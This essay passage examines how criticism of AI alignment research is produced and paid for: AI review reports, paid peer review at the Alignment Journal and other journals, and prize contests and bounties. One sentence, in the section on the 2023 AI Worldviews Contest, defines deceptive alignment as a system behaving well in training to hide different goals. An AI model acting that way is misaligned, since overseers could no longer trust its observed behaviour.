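People who read an AI report may also start to share its blind spots. UC Davis's *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes a mathematical model of this risk. If all the reviewers rely on the same AI assessment, their judgements become more alike, and an editor learns less from three reviews than from three independent opinions.

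The Alignment journal expects to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own. Its founders want to avoid anchoring, in which the first opinion people see pulls their own towards it. They admit that the delay may waste time if the AI raises something reviewers would have liked to address from the start. Given Shah's objection, the delay seems reasonable, because a reviewer who has read only the paper is more likely to make different mistakes from the AI.

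### Who sorts the objections

AI has made both papers and critiques easier to produce, and has increased the number of each. By Jessica's figures for TMLR, each submission would now get less than a third as much human attention as before if reviewers' total time had not increased. The additional AI critiques may therefore only keep up with the additional papers.

Someone also has to check the critiques. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who alleges that a team tested its system on training data, although the team documented that the two sets were separate. The team then has to refute a false allegation. In the paper's tests, when a review system tried to find as many concerns as possible, 96.3 per cent of those concerns still needed someone to confirm, narrow or reject them. The paper recommends revising existing criticisms before looking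 for more.

AI can do some of this checking, but it makes mistakes here too. When The Unjournal asked a model whether an AI critique had covered the experts' points on one paper, the model rated two objections about the cost of materials a 90 per cent match, although the expert had found a unit conversion error and the AI had objected to the wording of a question, a problem the authors had already acknowledged.

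Cheap AI reports change the public-good problem described earlier. The 300 casual readers of the lie-detector paper would never write a 20-hour critique to save themselves half an hour. But each might pay a dollar for an AI report and spend 20 minutes deciding which objections were sound. Each would save ten minutes overall, so all of them would have a reason to do it. Together they would spend 100 hours checking the same objections. If one person spent two hours checking them properly and published the answers, the other readers could save almost all of that time. Nobody does this, because that person would spend an hour and a half more than they saved.

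The sceptics are therefore right that raw objections are becoming abundant. But critique, in the sense of a reasoned assessment that readers can rely on, also includes checking those objections. Checking is now the scarce part, and the person who does it still gets little of the benefit.

An editor can check objections that are easy to verify. The Alignment journal's founders plan to use AI to search new submissions for serious problems that an editor could confirm from a paragraph or two of the paper. If the system proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flawed papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems.

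However, authors may start writing for the AI. Jessica distinguishes checks for basic failings, such as invented references or missing data, from checks that judge quality by signs of good practice. Once a journal automates the second kind, authors have a reason to focus on whatever the AI checks for. In a field that still lacks agreed methods, this could discourage exploratory work that has no standard checklist.

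### Whether AI makes it easier to sign a critique

A critic who publishes under her own name answers for every point, including those that an AI found, so she has to check each one. Using Kim and colleagues' figures, if each of GPT-5.2's criticisms has an 86 per cent chance of being correct and the mistakes are independent, a critique with five of these criticisms has a 52 per cent chance of containing at least one false objection. The chance would be 33 per cent with five criticisms from the best human reviewers.

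The Alignment journal tentatively plans to let reviewers use AI freely but hold them responsible for what they submit. Repeating an AI's error would be as serious as repeating a false claim heard from a colleague, and reviewers would have to disclose their use of AI to everyone in the review discussion. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* argues that authors can question a human reviewer and persuade her that she is wrong, but that it is unclear what persuading a bot would achieve.

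AI also doesn't reduce a funder's resentment. In the earlier example, a critic whose funder admired the lie-detector team stood to lose 27 hours on average from retaliation. If AI cuts the writing and checking from 20 hours to two, the total she stands to lose falls from 47 hours to 29, and the chance that none of the 20 teams writes the critique falls from 94 to 56 per cent. This is a big improvement, but without the risk of retaliation the chance would be about 3 per cent.

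Publishing unsigned AI reports could spare researchers from having to single out a powerful colleague's work. A website could run every new alignment preprint through several AI systems and post the results. Readers could verify a wrong calculation or a misquoted source themselves, without knowing who found it. They would have more trouble with an objection that depends on specialist judgement, such as a claim that an experiment on instructed lies reveals nothing about spontaneous ones. Many would want to know whether an expert agreed, and that expert would still have to decide whether to sign the criticism.

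## Does paying reviewers buy better reviews?

Anyone who checks an objection and publishes the answer gets little of the benefit, so paying for the work is the obvious remedy. The main test of this in alignment research is the Alignment Journal, which opened submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its first papers were still under review that month, but journals in economics, medicine and biology have already tried paying reviewers.

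### Who runs the journal and what it accepts

Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the journal's operations. Eight senior editors decide what to publish and usually recruit an action editor to lead each paper's review. One of the eight is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the MIT professor who stayed away from LessWrong. The journal also has seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who do not normally handle papers.

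The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled donor fund, is paying for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also contributed money, and NTT Research provides in-kind support. The journal operates under Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of a research fellowship, and is expected to become an independent nonprofit.

The Alignment Journal's fees will mostly buy criticism of theoretical work, because its scope is narrower than its name suggests. Its editors want theorems, formal frameworks and arguments "precise enough to be wrong", whose significance doesn't depend on any particular model or benchmark. They decline benchmark papers without review, along with interpretability papers that only report what researchers found inside a model. They would probably decline the lie-detector paper from the earlier sections too. They say they would like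 more refutations of published results, but a refutation of the lie detector would presumably have to meet the same standard.

*The Alignment Journal* began by inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that submissions were open. At about that time, the journal listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total. It had found three, and two of the papers had none. These figures are too early to show whether the fees attract reviewers.

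### What the fee rewards

The journal advertises payment with a bonus for early reviews. In April 2026 the Alignment Journal proposed a possible schedule, which it expected to adjust:

- $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract, a short public assessment of an accepted paper

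For a 20-page paper, a reviewer who submits a standard review a week early earns $600, which is the basic fee of $500 plus $100 for being early. A reviewer who submits an excellent review two weeks early earns $1,500, which is $1,000 for the review, $200 for being early and $300 for the abstract. If each review took 20 hours, as the lie-detector critique did, the reviewer would earn $30 an hour for the standard one and $75 an hour for the excellent one.

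The bonuses for speed and quality conflict. On a 20-page paper, an excellent grade earns the reviewer an extra $500, and each week's delay loses her $100. A reviewer who cared only about money would spend another week only if it raised her chance of an excellent grade by more than 20 percentage points. For a 10-page paper, the extra week would have to add 33 points, and for a 40-page paper only 11. The schedule therefore gives reviewers the strongest reason to hurry on short papers, although a dense ten-page proof can take longer to check than a 40-page essay.

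Paying by the page also gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. The founders think this can be appropriate, because long papers take more of a reviewer's time, and editors who don't pay for that time may waste it on long papers with small results.

The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable for review. They estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so review would add 1.5 to 6 per cent to the cost. Open-access journals often charge authors $1,000 to $5,000 just to publish.

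These comparisons show that the field can afford the fees, but whether they are worthwhile depends on how much time the reviews save readers. At $60 an hour, $3,000 pays for 50 hours of a researcher's time. If the reviews save each reader half an hour, the paper needs 100 readers to cover the fee. A paper on a specialised theorem may never have that many, though a reader who was about to build on a false theorem would save far more than half an hour. The calculation also overstates what the fee buys, because some reviewers would have written their reviews for free.

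### The ODYSSEY proceedings

The founders had already offered to pay reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 edition of a conference series on the mathematics of alignment. A useful review earned $200, an excellent one $400, and writing the reviewer abstract another $100. Papers had 2.5 reviews on average at about $300 each, so an average paper cost about $850 including the abstract. Reviewers were not paid extra for working quickly or for reviewing long papers.

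If every review was at least useful, an average of $300 implies that about half were graded excellent. The reviewers may have been very good, or the grade may have been easy to get.

First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The organisers wondered whether to tie payment to the whole exchange, though they recognised that the conference deadline could also explain why the first reports came faster. They had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstracts, but this rarely happened.

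As of April 2026, the organisers had not yet sent the payments or asked participants what they thought of them. They had offered money to all the reviewers, so there was no unpaid group for comparison. ODYSSEY is therefore useful evidence that a small alignment venue can grade reviews with few disputes, but it can't show whether the money improved the reviews.

### Trials in economics and medicine

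In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Chetty, Saez and Sándor randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. One group had six weeks to submit a report and another had four. A third had four weeks and was promised $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth that it would publish how long each referee took.

The shorter deadline alone made referees much faster, and the $100 payment cut the median time by roughly another eight days. Publishing referees' times had a smaller effect overall but worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of these policies much changed how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were.

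*Duration and quality of the peer review process* describes an earlier study by Thompson and colleagues in which paying referees cut the median wait for a first response from 90 days to 70. The share of first responses that took more than six months was 16 per cent without payment and 1 per cent with it. Thompson's team could not compare the quality of the reports.

The journal *Critical Care Medicine* ran a cleaner test of whether money makes people more willing to review. Between September 2023 and March 2024, it alternated every two weeks between offering $250 to everyone it invited to review original research and offering nothing. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers* reports that the journal invited 715 people, and that 53 per cent of those offered money accepted, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner.

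About 50 per cent of invited reviewers who were offered money submitted a review, compared with 42 per cent of those who were not. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) calls the increase modest. It was also expensive, because a journal has to pay the reviewers who would have worked for nothing as well as those the money persuades. For every 100 invitations, the journal would spend about $12,500 on 50 reviews, eight more than it would have received for free. Each additional review would therefore cost roughly $1,560, about six times the $250 fee.

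### Biology Open's contracted reviewers

The most striking results come from *Biology Open*, which changed much more than the fee. In a pilot from July to December 2024, the journal recruited reviewers in advance and put them under contract. It paid freelancers £220 per manuscript, which proved better value than paying others £600 a quarter to review up to three. Gorelick and Clark (2025), in *Fast & Fair peer review*, report that all 20 manuscripts in the pilot got a first decision within seven business days, with an average of 4.6 days.

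In spring 2025 the journal made the freelance system its standard process. Reviewers need at least five years' experience after their doctorate and have four days to submit a report. Editors grade every report. Daniel Gorelick, the editor-in-chief, told Wilson (2026) in *ECR Asks* that the journal doesn't pay for a poor review or hire the reviewer again. If a review is adequate but not very good, the reviewer gets an email listing what to improve next time.

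According to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*, contracted reviewers accepted 67 per cent of invitations and completed 98 per cent of the reviews they accepted. Unpaid reviewers accepted 23 per cent and completed 87 per cent. At those rates, an editor must send about 1.5 invitations to get one paid review and five to get one unpaid review. Gorelick gave Wilson a much lower completion rate for unpaid reviewers, "60-something percent", which would make the improvement look larger.

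| Journal | What reviewers were paid for | Invitations accepted | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics* | Meeting a four-week deadline ($100) | Little or no change | About 8 days faster | Little or no change |
| *Critical Care Medicine* | Completing a review ($250) | 53%, against 48% unpaid | About 1 day faster | No difference found |
| *Biology Open*, 2025 | A good review, on time (£220) | 67%, against 23% unpaid | First decision in 5.5 working days, against 37.7 | Fewer low scores |

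*Critical Care Medicine* and *Biology Open* offered similar fees, but acceptance of review invitations was five percentage points higher with payment at *Critical Care Medicine* and 44 points higher at *Biology Open*. The most likely explanation is that *Biology Open* was inviting people who had already agreed to do this kind of work at this speed. The fee may have helped recruit them, but offering money to people who have not signed up evidently has much less effect on acceptance.

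The journal's unpaid reviews also covered a different mix of papers than its paid ones. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that some manuscripts still went through the old process because the journal had no contracted reviewer with the right expertise. Others had come from sister journals that don't pay reviewers. Editors may find it harder to get quick reviews of unusual papers, whatever they pay.

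*Biology Open*'s overall acceptance rate stayed between 33 and 35 per cent from 2023 to 2025. Gorelick concludes from this that the journal stayed rigorous, but that doesn't follow, because careless reviewers could let through the same share of papers and still choose the wrong ones.

The journal's editors also scored the reviews themselves, which is better evidence that quality held up. But critics who publicly reviewed the pilot on PREreview pointed out that the editors used a crude three-level scale and apparently knew which reviewers had been in the paid scheme. They suggested getting scores from someone who did not know this. Gorelick's impression is that paid reviews are better, though he told Wilson that the journal had not yet done the statistics. Downes (2026) expects quality to decline as reviewers get used to the money and hurry to earn more of it. The 2025 results show no such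 decline, but they cover only the first year of regular payment.

EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) puts the pilot's total cost at £50,000 to £60,000, of which reviewers received only £16,820. Most of the rest went on staff and building the system, and £5,815 went to lawyers for drawing up contracts. The PREreview critics expected a longer-running scheme to cost perhaps £500 to £1,000 per article. *When peer review drags on* warns that journals may recover such costs by charging authors more, which would hurt junior researchers with little funding. The Alignment Journal expects to charge authors nothing, so it will need donors for as long as it pays reviewers.

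### Why quality hardly changed

Neither the economics trial nor the medical one paid for quality. The economics trial paid referees $100 for meeting a deadline, and the medical trial paid them $250 for finishing a review. A mediocre report earned as much as a brilliant one, so it would have been surprising if payment had improved the reports. The medical researchers also wanted faster reviews, and told Queen's University's *Peer review in the spotlight* that peer review had been too slow to get important research to doctors and policymakers.

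*Biology Open* did make payment depend on quality, but only by refusing to pay for bad reviews, so reviewers had a financial reason to meet the required standard but not to exceed it. The reported drop in low-scoring reviews is what one would expect from that incentive. None of these trials tested anything like the Alignment Journal's proposal to double the fee for an excellent review.

The trials also measured quality by how much a review helped the editor. *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025) describes the medical journal's 100-point scale, on which a review with mostly tangential comments scored between 61 and 70 and one that helped the editor reach a decision scored between 71 and 80. An editor who doesn't notice that an objection is wrong may still find it helpful. Editors scored only 205 of the 333 reports in the journal's trial. If scores typically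 varied by about ten points from one report to another, a trial of that size could easily have missed an improvement of less than four points.

The Alignment Journal could run a better test by randomly assigning each paper either a flat fee or the proposed bonus for excellence, with the same average payment under both. Experts who did not know which scheme applied would judge whether each objection was correct and important, as Kim and colleagues' experts did for AI reviews. At the current rate of nine reviewers for four papers, the journal would need about 90 papers to collect as many scored reports as the medical trial.

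A quicker method would be to plant errors in a few manuscripts with their authors' consent, as Litvak did to test AI reviewers. If each manuscript contained ten errors, even a dozen papers would give a useful comparison. Reviewers would have to agree in advance that some papers might contain planted errors. Knowing this could make them more careful than usual, but it would affect both groups.

### Paying for critique outside journals

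A journal's reviewers see only what authors choose to submit. The Unjournal, founded by the economist David Reinstein, pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, and publishes their evaluations whether or not a journal accepts the work. Its *Research candidates for evaluation* lists its main subjects as economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and research relevant to policy, including AI governance.

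In April 2026 The Unjournal's staff and advisers discussed whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. One candidate in the *Team Discussion* (2026) was a 2025 post by the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning. Ord had estimated from redacted charts how much the method improves with more computing power, and concluded that it was close to its practical limit. Many people had read the post, but few journals would send such informal work to a reviewer.

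When an organisation pays for critiques of public work, somebody has to choose which work to critique. The Unjournal scores candidate papers from 0 to 100 by how useful an evaluation would be, and anybody can suggest or rate papers. Visitors can hide the existing scores until they have given their own, which should reduce the copying described in the section on famous names. The method could also produce critiques of papers that many people skim but nobody relies on, because an organisation can weigh the benefit to all readers.

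LaLIST's *Rémunération pour l'évaluation par les pairs* (2026) describes a preprint about companies that pay researchers to assess manuscripts intended for journals.

In alignment, the best-known commissioned reviews concern a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. He estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked a group of researchers and philosophers to review the report, and published their reviews with Carlsmith's replies. The reviewers' estimates ranged from less than one in a million to more than three in four.

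That range suggests that Open Philanthropy did not simply pick people who agreed with Carlsmith, which partly answers Farquhar's worry that authors avoid critics with a different outlook. Readers could also see which steps of the argument each reviewer doubted. But the disagreement was about as wide after the reviews as before, much as Shah would have expected. The arrangement is also hard to copy for ordinary papers, because few have a large funder willing to organise a debate about them.

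### Whether money drives out better motives

Paying reviewers may weaken their other motives, a risk economists call **crowding out**. The founders of the Alignment Journal cite two standard examples. One is the argument that paying for blood discourages people who would have donated it. In the other, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for late pick-ups, and more parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were buying extra time.

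If crowding out occurs, a small fee is riskier than a large one. Suppose that enjoyment, learning and reputation are worth 12 hours of work to a critic, as in an earlier example, and that she values an hour at $60. If accepting a fee destroyed all those other rewards, a $600 fee, worth ten hours to her, would leave her two hours worse off than an unpaid volunteer. A $1,500 fee, worth 25 hours, would leave her 13 hours better off. Gorelick similarly thought that $15 or a bottle of wine would not motivate anyone, and pushed for more than the £220 his journal could afford.

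The field evidence is mostly reassuring. When *Critical Care Medicine* offered money, more people agreed to review. After Chetty and colleagues stopped paying referees, those who had been paid were no slower than those given the same deadline without pay. They had not become slower at other journals either. This matters for alignment because a scheme that drew effort away from unpaid conference reviewing would only move the shortage.

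By contrast, a 2013 laboratory experiment by Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues found that rewarding referees made their evaluations worse. The referees were volunteers playing an investment game designed to resemble peer review. Unlike real referees, they had no interest in the subject and no reputation among colleagues to protect, so the experiment mainly concerns their sense of fairness. The result still deserves weight because this is the only one of these studies that could check evaluations against a known right answer.

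Paying reviewers may weaken motivation more among alignment researchers than among economists, because many alignment researchers review papers out of a belief that their subject is unusually important. But the Alignment Journal invites people to volunteer for papers that interest them and pays them afterwards, so the fee adds to an interest they already have. The founders have said they will change or abandon the payments if they see bad effects.

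### Who grades the reviews and who can take the money

Under the April schedule, an editor's opinion could be worth $500 to the reviewer of a 20-page paper. The founders admit that editors may favour their friends, and that reviewers may suspect they lost the bonus for being too harsh or too kind. Both problems seem likely in a field where many experts know one another. The founders also mention letting the other reviewers of a paper decide how to divide a fixed sum. This would spread the power but give each reviewer a reason to mark down the others. A simpler safeguard would be to have a second editor grade the reviews without seeing who wrote them.

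Some of the most useful critics can't accept a fee, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and many foreign students on education visas in the United States. The journal intends to let these reviewers direct the money to a charity, which the founders expect to be a much weaker incentive. Paying for a student's travel instead doesn't generally help, because American tax and visa rules usually treat that as pay too. Money also matters least to senior people. Chetty and colleagues found this among tenured professors, and $600 is unlikely to motivate a well-paid researcher at an AI company.

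The founders also fear that outsiders will see the fees as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". Reviewing 100 papers a year at $3,000 each would cost the journal only $300,000, or about 0.05 per cent of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. But the suspicion is as much about close ties between funders and researchers as about money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both the journal and researchers whose work the journal might publish. Publishing each reviewer's total pay every year would let outsiders check whether the same few people keep getting the work.

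The journal's rules may expose a reviewer to resentment, and the fee does not protect her from it. Under the tentative plan, authors don't learn who their reviewers are during the review, or afterward if the journal rejects the paper. If the journal accepts it, the reviewers' names are published by default, although an editor can make an exception in unusual cases. A reviewer who argues against a paper that the journal then accepts will therefore usually be named to its authors, who may be able to guess which report was hers. In the earlier example, a critic whose funder admired the authors stood to lose 27 hours on average, or $1,620 at $60 an hour. That is more than the fee in the founders' example for an excellent review, delivered early, with the abstract included. A critic in that position would gain more from guaranteed permanent anonymity than from a doubled fee.

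## Do prizes and bounties draw out useful criticism?

A journal that pays reviewers chooses the paper and the reviewer, then pays for every acceptable report. In a prize contest, entrants choose what to criticise and do the work first, and the sponsor pays only those its judges rank highest. A bounty is closer to the journal's fee, because the sponsor names the target, often its own work, and pays for each real fault anyone finds.

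The best-documented contest is the 2022 Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, held by members of the effective altruism (EA) movement. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) announced it because they thought good criticism was undersupplied and feared that a growing movement would become too deferential. They invited criticism of anything in EA, from a single factual claim to the movement's philosophy, and set aside $100,000 for prizes. The money came from the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

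### The odds for an entrant

The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave 31 of them a total of $120,000. An entrant who knew nothing about her own chances could therefore have expected to win about $352 on average.

| Award | Entries | Chance of winning it | Contribution to the expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prizes, $65,000 in total | 4 | 1% | $191 |
| Second prizes, $5,000 each | 7 | 2% | $103 |
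| Honourable mentions, $1,000 each | 20 | 6% | $59 |
| Nothing | 310 | 91% | $0 |

A critique that took 20 hours, like the one of the lie detector, would have earned an average of $18 an hour in the contest, and more than half of that average comes from a 1 per cent chance of winning first prize. The Alignment Journal's proposed fees come to $30 an hour for a standard review of a 20-page paper, and every reviewer who does the work would be paid.

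A critic who values her time at $60 an hour needs $1,200 to cover 20 hours of work, so she should enter only if she thinks her expected prize is at least 3.4 times the average. If enjoyment, learning and reputation make up for 12 of those hours, an expected prize of 1.4 times the average is enough. Contests therefore appeal most to people who are confident, who would enjoy the work anyway or who have already done it.

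Sponsors who want new work have trouble reaching people who need funding before they can start. Someone who worked on LessWrong looked at the 16 awards made by an earlier prize for alignment research and found that every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had financial support that left them free to do so. This person had not entered because they expected a winning entry to take about a month. The organisers of the 2022 contest tried to reach people without such support by offering to help find money in advance for large projects.

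A contest looks cheap for the sponsor, but somebody has to read all the entries. If every entry took 20 hours, the 2022 contest produced 6,820 hours of work, worth about $409,000 at $60 an hour, for $120,000. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, and two of them, Gavin Leech and Bruce Tsai, supplied more than a quarter of the scores.

### What the entries contained

Leech read 170 entries and found dozens of new points, but most entrants repeated one another, and some of their complaints dated from 2011. He thought this could mean that effective altruism ignores its critics, or merely that critics don't read earlier criticism. Many of the academic papers attacked a version of the movement that was years out of date.

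He also thought the contest had accidentally led people to present mild disagreements and small improvements as opposition. The best criticism he knew of was never entered, because it would have looked unseemly for its author to win. The rules let other people nominate a critic's work in return for a 5 per cent commission, but that doesn't help an author who would be embarrassed to receive the prize.

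Some entries were clearly useful. One, which won $1,000, argued that GiveWell had not properly accounted for how the benefits of deworming fade over time. GiveWell agreed that a correction would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said that making it earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. Alex Bates won $25,000 for two posts, one of which rebuilt GiveWell's whole cost-effectiveness model. An expert the judges consulted described that kind of work as tedious and often thankless, which makes it a good candidate for a prize.

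Of the 11 entries that won $5,000 or more, only two were mainly about AI. Letting entrants choose their targets has this drawback for a field that wants criticism of particular papers. One of the two, Jennifer Lin's review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, won $20,000. Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of algorithms that is certain to contain a suitable one and small enough to search. If so, the computing power that evolution used does not set an upper limit on what developers would need.

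The judges thought Lin had found central weaknesses in the forecast but had offered too little help to people who must make decisions in the meantime. Readers then questioned the review's technical section, which dealt only with a simple kind of neural network. Lin replied that she had wanted to rebut one argument that current methods will scale, which relies on a theorem about what such networks can represent. Another reader searched Cotra's report for that argument and could not find it. The prize drew out a serious critique, and unpaid readers did some of the checking.

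### The entry about the sponsor's founder

On 31 August, a day before the deadline, a pseudonymous writer with no ties to the movement published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* (2022). Its main example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and one of the movement's largest donors. The writer argued that effective altruists had a reason to protect his reputation and play down criticism of him, perhaps without noticing. If he were caught up in a scandal, the movement would suffer too. As a first step, the writer wanted the movement to identify and publish its conflicts of interest.

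The writer also disclosed a conflict of interest. A pseudonym removed the fear of damage to their reputation, but the contest gave them a new reason to hold back, because they wanted to win and didn't want to antagonise a jury made up mostly of effective altruists. They said they had tried not to water down the argument "too much".

The entry won nothing, but one judge later hesitantly recommended it in a comment. The judge did not accept all its specific claims but thought that relying on a few donors was an important risk, and had not seen the argument on the forum before. When a reader of the winners' announcement complained that nobody had written a critique of the movement's lack of interest in where Bankman-Fried's wealth came from, another reader pointed out that something similar existed.

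FTX collapsed that November. After the news broke, a commenter spent a long time looking for *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. The commenter said that the piece had not predicted the fraud, but that events had made it more important.

None of this shows that the judges were protecting their sponsor. The entry described incentives and offered no evidence of wrongdoing, so a fair-minded judge could have preferred 31 other entries. One reader of the post argued that every source of money creates conflicts, and that ten large donors from ten industries would only spread them more widely. But the rules did not favour an entry like this one, because Vaintrob and colleagues had advised entrants against criticising a specific person's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking that person first. This is sensible advice for avoiding personal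 attacks, but it also discourages people from scrutinising a donor.

### Whether sponsors reward criticism they like

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had argued more broadly, in his own entry, that the contest would reward criticism of the movement's tactics and discourage challenges to its basic assumptions. He listed 21 of these assumptions.

The organisers said they wanted to reward work according to how far it changed the judges' minds about something important. Mowshowitz liked that test, but he argued that judges would instead score entries on the other virtues the organisers listed, such as being constructive and engaging with existing replies. If critics feel they need a solution before they can point out a problem, many will say nothing. He also objected that the judges were all insiders. This would be reasonable if they asked only whether an entry had changed their minds, since outsiders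 can't answer that for them, but it is a serious weakness if they also score other qualities.

The announcement said that entrants could point out a problem without solving it. It also said that work likely to change the movement's course significantly could win $100,000, but no entry received that award. Mowshowitz won $1,000 and later said that winning had, in a sense, proved his point. He still called his entry largely a failed experiment because he did not think it had changed minds.

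Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued almost the opposite in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022). In his experience, psychiatrists readily agree that their whole profession is racist but take offence if somebody asks why they prescribe one form of ketamine rather than another. Specific criticism is harder to accept because it tells identifiable people that they have made a mistake and should act differently, while sweeping criticism accuses nobody in particular and demands little. Alexander thought this was why a review of Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform had upset people, while posts urging effective altruists to be less individualistic had not.

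The results give Alexander some support. That review, which argued that $200 million of grants had done less good than the funder's other programmes, won $5,000, although Open Philanthropy's chief of staff was one of the judges. A pseudonymous list of failings at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helped run the contest, also won $5,000. Judges withdrew from decisions in which they had a conflict of interest. These awards suggest that the sponsors did not want only comfortable criticism.

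But by one forum user's count, only four of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism itself, as a sceptical outsider might. A judge with minority views in the movement noticed that its loudest online critics had not taken part, and suggested this was because people who want the movement to disappear have no wish to improve it. So we can't tell from the count whether the judges rejected fundamental criticism or received little of it. Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000 for a broad critique, proposed a second panel of the movement's opponents. About 236 of the entries came through the EA Forum, so outsiders could still rank a sample of them and compare their choices with the judges'.

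Leech thinks a fundamental challenge hardly changes people's minds when they first read it. It makes them notice a problem slightly sooner the next time it comes up, and after about three years they have changed their minds and forgotten why. If he is right, judges who must choose winners within weeks will overlook this kind of criticism even if they act in good faith.

A sponsor could hold back a third of the prize money and award it two or three years later, much as LessWrong's annual review waits before judging posts. Late judging would still reward some lucky guesses, and critics who need money soon would value a delayed award less. The sponsor could also go bankrupt, as FTX did, before paying the rest.

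### A contest that hardly moved its sponsor

Open Philanthropy launched its narrower AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 to solicit new arguments about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners. Two won $50,000 each, two won $37,500 each and two won $25,000 each. Prize money averaged $1,667 per entry, almost five times as much as in the 2022 contest, but only 4 per cent of entries won anything.

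One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to hide different goals, is less than 1 per cent likely by default. Bates, who had rebuilt GiveWell's model, won another $25,000 for a paper on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk.

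Most of these winners thought AI was less dangerous, or further away, than Open Philanthropy did, so the funder was not simply paying people to agree with it. But when readers asked what Open Philanthropy had learned, Schukraft told them not to take the entries as having moved the judges' views "a ton". He had already said that the judges did not endorse every argument and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

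A critique can be worth paying for even if it doesn't change the funder's mind, because a funder that has searched hard for the best objections and found them unconvincing has better reason for its views. Readers could not tell whether this had happened, because the announcement didn't say which arguments the judges had accepted. For this reason, one reader, who had published a rebuttal to the essay on financial markets, expected the entrants' and judges' work to be wasted. Others worried that the list of winners made the funder look less concerned about AI than it was. The judges could have answered both complaints by each publishing a probability of catastrophe before and after reading the entries, with a sentence explaining any change.

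The six prizes totaled $225,000. That would pay for reviews of 75 papers at $3,000 per paper, the rate the Alignment Journal's founders consider reasonable. However, the reviewers would check particular results rather than a funder's whole outlook.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes. Schukraft called its results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. As in 2022, someone involved in the judging thought the best challenge came from outside the contest, but this time the funder rewarded it.

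### Critiques of alignment plans in a few days

AI-Plans, a website that collects proposals for aligning AI, has held contests for criticism of alignment research, which its founder, Kabir Kumar, calls critique-a-thons. *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon* proposed a $500 prize fund for the best critiques. By December 2023 the fund had grown to $1,000. *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* offered $400, $250 and $150 for the best critiques, plus smaller prizes for adding the most critiques to the site, not counting critiques that users had voted below zero.

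For the main prizes, participants worked in pairs. One argued that a criticism was correct and the other argued against it. They swapped sides the next day, then wrote up what remained of the criticism. This could improve a critique at almost no expense, because each critic hears the obvious replies before publishing. But a past participant said that very few people had taken part in the previous event, and that anyone with a few spare hours could make "easy money".

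Judges were also hard to find. One event produced more than 40 critiques, which the organisers narrowed to 11 finalists. They then had to appeal for judges in *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*.

Those who did judge could disagree sharply. The third-place critique in December 2023 examined an OpenAI paper on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. According to *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*, Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind, gave it 9 out of 10 for accuracy. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rated it 2. He thought the critique was wrong about the paper's chess test and did not address whether the method would help with AI capable of killing everyone. An anonymous judge from a major AI company gave it 4 for accuracy and thought it far too pessimistic.

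The judges were partly answering different questions, much as Rohin Shah would have predicted for a field divided into schools of thought. The organisers also averaged every number, so a judge who scored accuracy and communication separately counted twice as much as Soares, who gave one overall rating. Giving each judge equal weight would have lowered the critique's score from 6.3 to 5.8.

The anonymous judge thought even the winning critique, of a DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences, contained several false or unsupported claims along with much useful information. Its other accuracy scores were 8 or higher, and Soares gave it 5, his highest mark among the published reviews. That is a respectable result for a $400 prize and a few days' work, but a reader would still need an expert to tell which claims were sound.

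### Paying for errors in one forecast

The most productive payments were among the smallest. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years. According to its *About Us* page, the nonprofit offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

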